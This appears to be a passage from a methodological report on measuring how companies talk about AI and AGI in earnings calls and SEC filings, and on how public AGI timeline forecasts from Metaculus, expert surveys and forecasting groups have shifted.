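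The consulting firm Accenture found the largest increase, in an analysis of more than 70,000 transcripts from 10,452 companies. *There were over 30,000 mentions of AI on earnings calls* (Estrada, 2024) reports that mentions rose 60-fold, from about 500 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than 30,000 in the third quarter of 2023. The headline refers to AI, but the article counts mentions of "the tech" right after describing ChatGPT as a form of generative AI. It doesn't give the search term, so it's unclear whether the count covers AI in general or only generative AI.

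Accenture's starting figure of 500 mentions is too low to be a count of "AI". Seventy thousand transcripts over seven quarters is about 10,000 a quarter, so 500 mentions would be one for every 20 calls. FactSet's averages imply that about 50 companies in the S&P 500 alone were already saying "AI" each quarter. Ten mentions at each would account for all 500, leaving none for the other 10,000 companies. So Accenture probably searched for "generative AI" or a similar phrase. The final figure fits this explanation less well. It works out at about three mentions a call, which seems like a lot for generative AI alone, since Reuters found 3.7 for AI of any kind in the S&P 500 that summer. The 60-fold rise shouldn't be cited as growth in talk about AI until someone checks the search term.

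Accenture and FactSet also date calls differently. Accenture's data end in September 2023, so its "third quarter" must mean calls held from July to September. FactSet assigns most of those calls to the second quarter, because managers were presenting second-quarter results. A chart that matched the two series by quarter label would misalign them by three months.

| Count | Companies | What it counts | Search words |
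|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | S&P 500 | Calls with at least one mention | "AI" |
| Reuters | S&P 500 companies that have reported so far | Share of calls; mentions per call | "AI" or "artificial intelligence" |
| Bloomberg | Stoxx Europe 600 | Total mentions | "AI" |
| Accenture | 10,452 companies | Total mentions | Unclear, probably generative AI |

Each series can still be compared with its own past. A rise in three series in the same season is better evidence than a rise in one, as long as nobody averages them.

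### The apparent peak of 2024

In 2024 several counts suggested that companies were losing interest in AI. In March, S&P Global (2024), which also sells transcripts, wrote that AI hype was starting to calm, citing three quarters of steady mentions by S&P 500 companies. That summer, Sherwood News' *Companies are talking about AI considerably less than before* raised the possibility that "peak AI" had passed. In the FactSet transcripts it analysed, mentions by big companies seemed to have declined or levelled off after a record first quarter, while mentions by companies of all sizes had peaked in the last quarter of 2023. Sherwood's possible explanations were that people had lost interest, that AI had become too ordinary to mention, or that it was a bubble.

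Sherwood acknowledged that it was writing before all the companies had reported. Comparing an unfinished earnings season with a finished one exaggerates a decline or creates a false one. When Butters published the second-quarter count for S&P 500 companies in September, it was 210, almost unchanged from a revised 211 for the first quarter.

The count stayed at 212 for the third quarter of 2024, rose to 247 in the fourth and, after a dip, reached 292 by the second quarter of 2025. The headline about companies talking "considerably less" was therefore wrong about large companies, and mentions had not reached a lasting peak.

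In *AI and Productivity* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis confirmed the pause with a different measure and a much larger collection, about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American companies. They picked out sentences about productivity and used a language model to identify those that also involved AI. The share involving AI was near zero before ChatGPT, rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and accelerated in 2025, when it reached roughly 15%.

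Two other declines also proved temporary. In December 2023, Butters reported a 16% fall from the previous quarter, with declines in nine of the eleven sectors, but the count recovered almost completely the next quarter. In June 2025, Butters reported a 14% fall, from 243 to 210. Those calls took place just as the Trump administration announced large tariffs, and "uncertainty" came up at 415 companies. A call lasts about an hour, so managers may have spent time on tariffs that they would otherwise have spent on AI. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits what happened the next quarter, when mentions of "uncertainty" fell back and mentions of "AI" jumped.

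Drops like these are to be expected when so many companies mention AI only a few times. A company can easily go from two passing mentions in one quarter to none in the next without changing its plans. A single lower quarter is therefore poor evidence of a peak. Two or three in a row would be much better evidence, if the earnings seasons were complete and mentions per call were also falling.

### When nearly every call mentions AI

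A document share can't exceed 100%, and it stops registering change as it nears that limit, which is called saturation. In the technology sector, the share of calls mentioning AI reached 91% in the first quarter of 2024, so it could rise only a few more points however much managers talked about AI. Almost all later growth in FactSet's count had to come from other sectors. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, the total rose by 127 calls, and technology companies accounted for 12 of them.

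Two more sectors are now in the same position. In Butters's June 2026 count, 94% of communication services calls and 92% of financials calls included "AI". Only about nine of the 161 calls that didn't include the term were in these three sectors.

One way to compare groups near the ceiling with groups further down is to use odds, the number of calls with the term divided by the number without it:

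odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the document share. In the second quarter of 2024, about 59 of 65 technology calls included "AI", which gives odds of 9.8. By the first quarter of 2026 it was about 71 of 73, or 35.5, an increase of 3.6 times. For the whole index, the odds rose from about 0.7 to 2.1, or 2.9 times. On this scale technology companies changed at least as much as the rest, although their share rose by only six points. The odds become unstable close to the ceiling, however. If just one of the two remaining technology companies had mentioned AI, the odds would have doubled to 72.

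Counting every mention of AI, rather than the number of calls that mention it, avoids a ceiling on measured growth. Daily Chartbook's *AI-related mentions on S&P 500 earnings calls excluding Information Technology* (2026), a newsletter headline from August, puts these mentions at roughly 2.7 times the previous year's level. FactSet counts calls that include "AI", so its measure could not have shown a rise of that size. In the second quarter of 2025, 222 of about 430 calls outside the technology sector included the term, so the count would not have doubled even if every one of those companies had mentioned it a year later. The 2.7 figure is rough because the headline doesn't define "AI-related", but the limit on FactSet's count doesn't depend on the exact figure.

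With mention counts, a few companies that talk about AI a lot can again skew the results, and longer calls will contain more of every word. It therefore makes sense to report the median mentions per 1,000 words alongside the document share for each sector. The St. Louis Fed's method of classifying sentences can also register further growth, since a share of 15% is far below 100%.

Saturation can also hide a decline. If every bank cut its discussion of AI from ten minutes to one sentence, the share of bank calls that mention AI would not change.

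## Finding out what companies mean by AI and AGI

In annual reports filed in 2026, 437 of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, mentioned AI, but only Meta used AGI language. These figures come from The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), which presents the company's AGI Disclosure Index. The Motley Fool sells investment advice, so it gains if readers think AGI matters to their portfolios, but its count of AGI language in filings seems to be the only one published.

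### The AGI Disclosure Index

The Motley Fool's index covers SEC filings from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. It tracks five terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". A mention counts only if the company is discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. This rule should exclude uses of "AGI" to mean adjusted gross income, as well as general remarks about where technology is heading. Jensen Huang's announcements that AGI has arrived don't count either, because he made them on a podcast and on X.

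"Artificial superintelligence" adds nothing to the list, since any text that contains it also contains "superintelligence". The list omits the two-word "super intelligence", which helps keep Trump's new name for AI out of the last two weeks of the index.

The Motley Fool found 29 companies that had used at least one of the index's five terms, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. About 1.4 companies a month adopted the terms after that date, compared with about 0.3 a month in the previous two and a half years. The increase came as several executives were distancing themselves from "AGI". Both trends can occur together because the index combines the five terms, and Meta drew attention to "superintelligence" by naming a laboratory after it on June 30, 2025. Separate totals for each term would show how many of the 21 companies wrote "AGI".

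The total of 29 can never fall, because a company that mentioned AGI in one press release in 2023 still counts in 2026, even if it never used the word again. The number of companies that mention AGI each year would measure attention better.

The 29 companies are also a small share of listed companies. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, collected about 7,000 American annual reports for each year from 2020 to 2024. If the index covers about as many companies, 29 is roughly 0.4% of them. The 29 include seven of the 515 large companies, or 1.4%.

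The index combines annual and quarterly reports with press releases filed on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce news. Some of those releases are close to advertising. In Meta's July 2025 earnings release, Mark Zuckerberg said he was "excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and judged around two-thirds overwhelmingly positive.

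One of The Motley Fool's main findings is that 14 companies describe AGI as an opportunity and only six as a risk. Companies announce opportunities in press releases but list most of their risks in annual reports, where Meta was the only large company to use the terms. The difference may therefore reflect the type of document as much as what companies think. It is also small, since reclassifying four of the 14 would make the two groups equal.

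### The missing count for earnings calls

Nobody seems to have published a count of "AGI" or "superintelligence" on earnings calls. The nearest thing is a count of "OpenAI". Axios' *OpenAI is the hot buzzword on corporate earnings calls* (2025) reports that AlphaSense, which sells searchable transcripts, found 31 mentions of the company on major companies' calls partway through the autumn 2025 season. Axios links them to OpenAI's growing role in the market and its partnerships with companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. These mentions aren't necessarily about AGI, since a manager can discuss a contract with OpenAI without having any view on AGI.

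Anyone with a set of transcripts could fill this gap by searching for the five terms and excluding hits for Ag Growth International and Alamos Gold. A person could probably read every remaining hit. The results should separate managers' remarks from analysts', and statements about AGI from mentions of Meta's laboratory by name.

### Labelling sentences with a language model

AI comes up too often for researchers to read every mention, so they combine a keyword search, a language model and a hand check, as suggested earlier for newspapers. They use the model to classify each sentence by fixed criteria, such as whether the speaker is describing the past or the future, and then add up the results for each company and period.

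The St. Louis Fed economists, who measured how much of the productivity talk in 490,000 transcripts involved AI, also used their model to study what managers meant. The model first removed irrelevant sentences, such as those about a "productive meeting", which left about 911,000. It then labeled each one by whether productivity was rising or falling and whether the change had already happened.

About 95% of the AI-related sentences referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the productivity sentences that didn't involve AI. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If companies had begun to realize the gains they promised in 2023, we might expect more sentences about results by 2025. But managers may have kept announcing new projects as old ones paid off.

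### Correcting the model's mistakes

A model can mislabel many sentences and still support a good estimate of the total, provided that people check a random sample. Suppose a model labels 3,000 of 20,000 passages as descriptions of AI already in use. A person checks 1,000 of the 20,000, chosen at random, and finds 40 that the model wrongly labelled as current use and 25 that it missed. Each checked passage stands for 20, so:

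corrected total = 3,000 + (25 − 40) × 20 = 2,700

The 95% interval is about 2,400 to 3,000. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) used a more elaborate version of this method on 26,279 passages about AI in S&P 500 companies' SEC filings. The model labelled each passage three times, and a passage counted as current use only if at least two runs agreed. Karasan then chose 1,000 passages to check, most of them at random within groups, such as one sector in one period, and gave more weight to passages from groups with fewer checks.

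The correction is only as accurate as the hand labels. In Karasan's study, a person labelled the first 200 passages without seeing the model's answers, but a later review with AI assistance changed labels on 68 of them. In *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), a study of British annual reports, one person labelled 474 passages and then re-examined every case where the model disagreed. That process tends to overstate the model's accuracy, because nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the model were both wrong.

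Even so, Jaworski and Sutton found large errors. Their model found 97% of the passages in which a company described its own use of AI, but only 57% of the passages it gave that label belonged there. It therefore labelled about 250 passages this way, compared with 147 in the checked labels. The model also labelled 40 passages as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. A researcher who hadn't checked them might have published those 40 as incidents.

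### Optimism as a word count

The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) measures how positive companies are about AI with a much simpler method. The economists find each sentence on a call that contains a term such as "AI" or "machine learning", then count positive and negative words from a standard financial dictionary:

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words in AI sentences) ÷ all sentences in the call

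A company is "AI positive" in a given quarter if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for all calls since 2012. The share of AI-positive companies grew from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% by the third quarter of 2025.

The score depends on both how much a company talks about AI and how positive its tone is. Suppose ten of the 400 sentences in a call are about AI, and those ten contain six positive words and two negative ones. The score is (6 − 2)/400, or 0.01. If all three counts double in a later call of the same length, the score doubles to 0.02, although the tone hasn't changed. The economists report that the rise came partly from more companies discussing AI and partly from a more positive tone among those that did. Counting words from a list can also misclassify a sentence such as "AI has not improved our margins", because "improved" counts as positive.

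Optimistic talk about AI went with higher capital spending, but mainly at a few companies. The largest AI-positive companies contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points that all AI-positive companies added to growth in capital spending in 2025. Most of this came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive companies didn't increase their investment much.

Estimates of how positive companies are about AI depend on what researchers measure. The St. Louis Fed's model classified 95% of AI-related productivity sentences as describing rising productivity. An earlier study from the same bank, *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025), classified just over 30% of sentences about AI as optimistic, 10% as pessimistic and the rest as neutral. The 30% is a share of all sentences about AI, including plain descriptions of products, while the 95% covers only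 those about productivity, which managers seldom connect with AI unless they expect an improvement.

*Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025) tried to measure technical discussion without relying on buzzwords. A language model converted each answer on an earnings call, and the summaries of highly cited computer science papers from the previous three years, into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. The more closely an answer resembled the average paper, the higher its score. Companies with higher scores had higher market values relative to their assets, even after Soto accounted for how often they said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The buzzword count itself had almost no relationship with value, which suggests that investors can partly tell technical discussion from the use of buzzwords. The method can also pick up answers that are mainly about other subjects,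 such as one from 2015 in which a drug company described its "big data" approach to cancer biology.

### How many companies use AI

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to separate adoption from hype. They extracted every paragraph about AI from companies' annual reports and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score each company from 1 to 5. The examples below are from 2024, and the shares are from 2025.

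| Score | Meaning | Example | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current use, though the report may name AI as a risk | Everest expects AI regulation to raise costs | 18% |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains staff to help customers with AI products | 61% with score 3 |
| 3 | AI in specific products or operations | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud | 61% with score 2 |
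| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | FedEx uses AI to make its operations more efficient | 10% |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and operations | Meta uses AI across its products | 11% |

The share with a score of 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, far below the two-thirds of S&P 500 calls that mention AI according to FactSet (2026). Some scores are debatable. For example, part of the FedEx passage is about robots and driverless vehicles that the company was still testing, which sounds more like a 2 or a 3.

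To check their scores, Yu and colleagues compared industry averages with outside data. The correlation was 0.76 with a Census Bureau survey on AI use, and 0.87 in 2025 with payments for AI products recorded by Ramp, a corporate card provider. These high correlations show only that the scores put industries in roughly the right order. If every company's score were one point too high, the correlations would be the same, but the 21% would be badly wrong. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) made a similar check on earnings calls and found that the industries whose calls described the most use of generative AI also mentioned it most in job advertisements.

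Small changes in the question can produce very different totals. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found at least one quantified effect of AI at 25% of S&P 500 companies in the first quarter of 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. One example is the toymaker Hasbro, which claimed that AI had cut the time from concept to prototype by about 80%. A month before Morgan Stanley's report, Goldman Sachs found an effect in specific uses at only 10%, although 70% of companies were talking about AI. Neither figure is much use unless readers know what the bank counted as an effect.

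In Karasan's results, passages about AI that companies already use became more common, but most of the added AI passages were about something else. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing grew 6.3-fold. Passages about AI already in use grew 3.3-fold, so their share fell from 25.8% to 13.5%. If the earlier number of AI passages is set at 100, the total rises to 630, and passages about current use rise from about 26 to 85. Those passages therefore account for 59 of the 530 added, or 11%.

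The other 89% were mostly general or unclear statements rather than plans or trials. Karasan calls this dilution rather than displacement, which would have meant fewer reports of actual use. Someone who saw only the falling share might conclude that companies were using AI less.

### Sceptical talk in the total

A count of "AI" mentions also rises when people express doubts about AI. Business Insider's *Talk of an 'AI bubble' is exploding on earnings calls* reports that AlphaSense found "AI" within five words of "bubble" in 42 transcripts between October and December 2025, up from five in the previous quarter, 24 in all of 2024 and nine in 2023. The count would include all 42, just as it would include a transcript in which a chief executive announces a new AI product.

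However, several of the executives Business Insider quotes were denying that there was a bubble, including Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who called it a "supposed AI bubble". The figure of 42 is therefore better evidence that investors were worried than that managers were. *AI tops CEO earnings calls as bubble fears intensify* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that another firm, IoT Analytics, also found a sharp rise in talk of a bubble in a set of about 10,000 calls.

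AlphaSense's count includes investor conferences as well as earnings calls, and Su was speaking at a conference. But Korn Ferry's *A 740 Percent Increase in What?* places the rise on third-quarter earnings calls and cites it alongside FactSet's 306 S&P 500 calls that mentioned AI. Most talk of AI that autumn was not about a bubble. Dividing 42 by 306 gives 14%, but the true share could be much lower because AlphaSense doesn't limit its count to those calls.

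### The gain from sounding advanced

Managers have a financial reason to exaggerate what their companies do with AI, a practice known as AI washing. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares the AI claims of Chinese listed companies with their actual AI investment between 2018 and mid-2025. Exaggerated talk barely predicted how much a company invested. Among companies that were short of money, those that exaggerated more tended to invest less. The shares of companies that exaggerated most rose at first and fell later, so a manager who planned to sell soon could benefit.

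AGI suits promotion even better than AI does, because nobody can yet check a promise about it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that its vagueness and distance help keep investors interested. The argument is theoretical rather than based on measurement, but the vagueness is real. For example, a company that says it is "building toward superintelligence" has not committed to a product, date or test.

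False claims about existing products carry more risk. Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington (2026), in *Market Trends 2025/26*, explain that the SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI, but its general ban on misleading investors still applies. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the SEC has already fined companies for misleading statements about AI. In 2025 the SEC also charged Presto Automation, which makes technology for restaurants, over claims about its AI product. Morrison (2026), in *AI Legal Risk Disclosure, SEC Scrutiny, and Legal Proceedings*, notes that AI is among the SEC's examination priorities for 2026.

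These penalties do less to restrain talk about the future. American law protects many forward-looking statements that carry suitable warnings, and it is hard to prove that someone didn't sincerely expect a gain. Since about 95% of AI productivity remarks on calls concern future gains, regulators could challenge few of them.

### Whether filings are more reliable than calls

Yu and colleagues chose annual reports because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. Executives who sign a false report risk lawsuits and criminal charges. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes companies in China that keep their annual reports cautious but make bolder claims about AI in investor videos and on social media. If American companies do the same, a claim in an annual report deserves more trust than one made only on an earnings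 call.

But the fear of lawsuits that discourages companies from boasting about AI also encourages them to warn about its risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the section that describes their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) interprets the growth of AI in risk sections as a sign that companies see AI as a potentially material risk. Some surely do, but a company's lawyers can also add a warning because competitors have one.

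In 2025, 41.2% of the British reports Jaworski and Sutton studied named AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained what they call substantive disclosure, which describes a specific mechanism along with concrete measures or targets. Pure boilerplate was also uncommon. Only about 11% of the reports that named AI as a risk relied mainly on statements that could appear in any company's report, such as their example, "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". Most of the rest named an area of concern, such as regulation, without saying how it might hurt the company or what the company was doing about it. The objection that lawyers copy standard text is therefore partly right, but vagueness is a bigger problem.

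Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 statements about AI risks from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and cyberattacks also came up often. None of the statements was about dangerous capabilities of AI systems, so a rise in AI risk warnings is very weak evidence that companies worry about superintelligence.

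Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) compared filings directly with calls in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, which few studies have done. They measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Companies whose shares moved more closely with this growth were more likely to mention AI agents over the next six months. This result was almost the same in both sources. For each standard deviation increase in the measure, the chance of a mention rose by 1.39 percentage points in filings and by 1.46 points in managers' remarks on calls.

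The choice matters more when studying what a mention means. The business section of an annual report is the best place to look for AI that a company uses, while earnings calls are better for seeing what managers want investors to believe. Risk sections tend to keep old paragraphs, so it makes sense to count only new wording there. A program can find new wording by comparing each paragraph with the company's previous report and with other companies' reports, using the five-word runs described earlier for finding copies of news stories.

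For AGI, a person could read the relevant filings of all 29 companies and record the type of document, whether the wording is new, and whether the company says what AGI would do or when it might come. Meta's 2026 annual report defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, so it doesn't use the word only in a laboratory's name.

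## Collecting forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Many public forecasts of AGI's arrival are too vague to compare. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that leaders of AI companies tend to put AGI two to five years away but don't clearly define it. If one of them later gives an earlier date, a listener can't tell whether the leader's forecast or definition of AGI has changed.

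A usable record of AGI forecasts needs a fixed question and a definition of AGI that an outsider could use to decide whether it had arrived. It also needs dated forecasts collected repeatedly from a known group, ideally the same people each time. No public record seems to meet all of these conditions.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. It combines the entries into a community forecast that gives recent ones more weight. The site has two long-running questions on AGI, both from 2020. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the one on "weakly general" AI in January, and the stricter question on "general" AI followed in August. Each asks when someone will first publicly announce a single system that can do four things:

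| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Reasoning or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
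| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Play or manual skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car |

Both forecasting questions require a system integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on a task, so a company can't satisfy either by bundling four specialist programs. The software designer Andy Matuschak quotes the rules in an online note.

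These tests are clear, but they aren't what most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours considers the strong question too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too lenient because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", yet the weak question was still open in October 2025, more than two years after that model came out. A Metaculus date is therefore a forecast of when a system will pass these tests, and someone who enters 2033 may think AGI in another sense will come sooner or later.

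### How the medians moved

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The closest available reading to mid-2023 is from late March, shortly after GPT-4 came out. It comes from the title of a forum post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), which implies dates of about 2025 and 2033. The strong median therefore fell by about seven years in five months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that period, so these two readings aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

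The weak median was 11 December 2026 on a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* saved in December 2024, and it had moved to October 2027 by late October 2025. The strong median was 2031 in December 2024. Saved copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show that it had moved to April 2030 by 22 February 2025, July 2032 by 9 August and June 2033 by late October. The most recent strong reading, on a copy that Longterm Wiki fetched on 15 March 2026, is September 2032. That was months before GPT-6 Astra, so anyone using the series should take a new one.

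Recording dates is safer than recording years remaining. The strong median was about 2033 in both March 2023 and October 2025, but a headline giving the years remaining would have changed from "ten years away" to "under eight years away".

Part of the move to later dates in 2025 is simple arithmetic. Let F(t) be the probability that forecasters give to arrival by date t. If date c passes without AGI and nobody learns anything else, the new median is the date t for which

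F(t) = (1 + F(c)) ÷ 2

In December 2024 the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Once 10 September 2025 had passed without its arrival, the median should have moved to the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance, probably in early 2028. The median in late October was earlier than that, at October 2027, so the ten-month delay from December 2026 is no evidence of growing doubt.

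The same correction would explain only part of the change on the strong question. If forecasters in February 2025 gave a tenth of the probability to dates before late October, the correction would have moved the median from April 2030 to about the end of 2031. The median moved to June 2033, so roughly a year and a half of the change needs another explanation, such as new doubts or new forecasters.

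Forecasts also swung widely before ChatGPT. A commenter on *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction* recalls a median of 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 by October 2021. 80,000 Hours puts the 2020 median 50 years away, or around 2070. Both may be right, because the comment seems to be about the weak question and 80,000 Hours describes the strong one. A median is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its question.

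### Surveys of researchers and a standing panel

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in 2023. The median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks moved from 2059 to 2047, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* (80,000 Hours gives the change as 13 years rather than 12). For AI that outperforms people at all occupations, the 2023 median was 2116, which is 69 years later than for all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The wording of the question therefore made far more difference than the year between the surveys, which included ChatGPT's release. Perhaps some respondents imagined that people would still want human priests, or perhaps they answered quickly. The surveys also track a profession rather than the same individuals. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that 17%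 of the researchers contacted in 2022 responded, and that only 45 of the 740 respondents had taken part in the previous survey, in 2016.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to recording belief because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, its organisers asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

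The experts' median date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. Interpolating between 2050 and the experts' 75% point, 2065, puts this at about 2057. That date is only an estimate because it combines medians that may come from different people. Panelists also have to predict each other's opinions, so someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2040.

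The panel's AGI dates were collected only once, so they can't show a change, but the panel has answered a broader question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. New members can't have caused these increases, because the comparison excludes them. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

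### Revisions by named forecasters

A series of forecasts from one person can't shift because the group of forecasters changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The median dropped to 2027 around the time Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in late 2022. It was still 2027 in January 2025 and moved to 2028 the next month.

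Two months later, the project published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes the arrival of superhuman AI. Readers can easily mistake the year in the title for a median forecast. The authors later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

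The project's later updates use other milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The February 2025 forecast of 2028 was for AGI, so the two dates are not directly comparable. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

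The sharpest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is much closer to AGI as most people define it.

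Lifland and colleagues attribute their change of view to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is rough, and the group would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

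Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch the news for signs of global catastrophe, has also shortened its forecast for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The record should keep the term "superhuman AI", since it may be a higher bar than AGI. The range of members' forecasts would also be worth recording. Sentinel gives this range in its regular reports, for example 36% to 65% around a combined 52% for an American airstrike on Venezuela. The two November revisions may reflect the same evidence, in which case they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

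### Weaknesses of the record

A group's median forecast can move without any member changing their mind. Suppose five people forecast 2027, 2029, 2030, 2034 and 2040, so the median is 2030. If two more people join and forecast 2036 and 2045, the median becomes 2034. The number of forecasters on the strong Metaculus question rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between the copies saved in February and August 2025, while the median shifted to a date more than two years later. Metaculus's totals don't show how much of that shift came from the 242 newcomers, or how many earlier forecasters had stopped updating.

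Forecasts vary between groups even when the definition of AGI stays the same. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in a tournament used the definition from the strong Metaculus question. Their median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, while Metaculus users gave a 50% chance by 2040. People who choose to forecast AGI on a website are probably more interested in AI than most, and often expect more from it. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median forecast of 2033 for AGI. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

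Medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. The middle half of the probability on the strong Metaculus question ran from October 2026 to April 2038 in the February 2025 copy, and from October 2028 to June 2045 in the October 2025 copy. The early end moved two years later and the late end more than seven, so the range widened from 11.5 years to nearly 17. The median moved about three years later, so a record of medians alone would miss most of the change.

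Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the strong question, displays a mean expected date, which was 2036 in one undated copy of the page. A few forecasts of very late dates can pull the mean well past the median, so this figure doesn't belong in the same column as medians.

A record of forecasts also shows what forecasters believed about AI, even if they were wrong. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. In the spring 2026 panel, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. The panelists may well have changed their AGI dates since then.

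None of these groups represents the public or investors. The panel's members of the public gave a median of 2037 for when AI would reach eight hours on the same measure, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Researchers have to infer investors' expectations from prices such as bond yields.

### Readings for comparison

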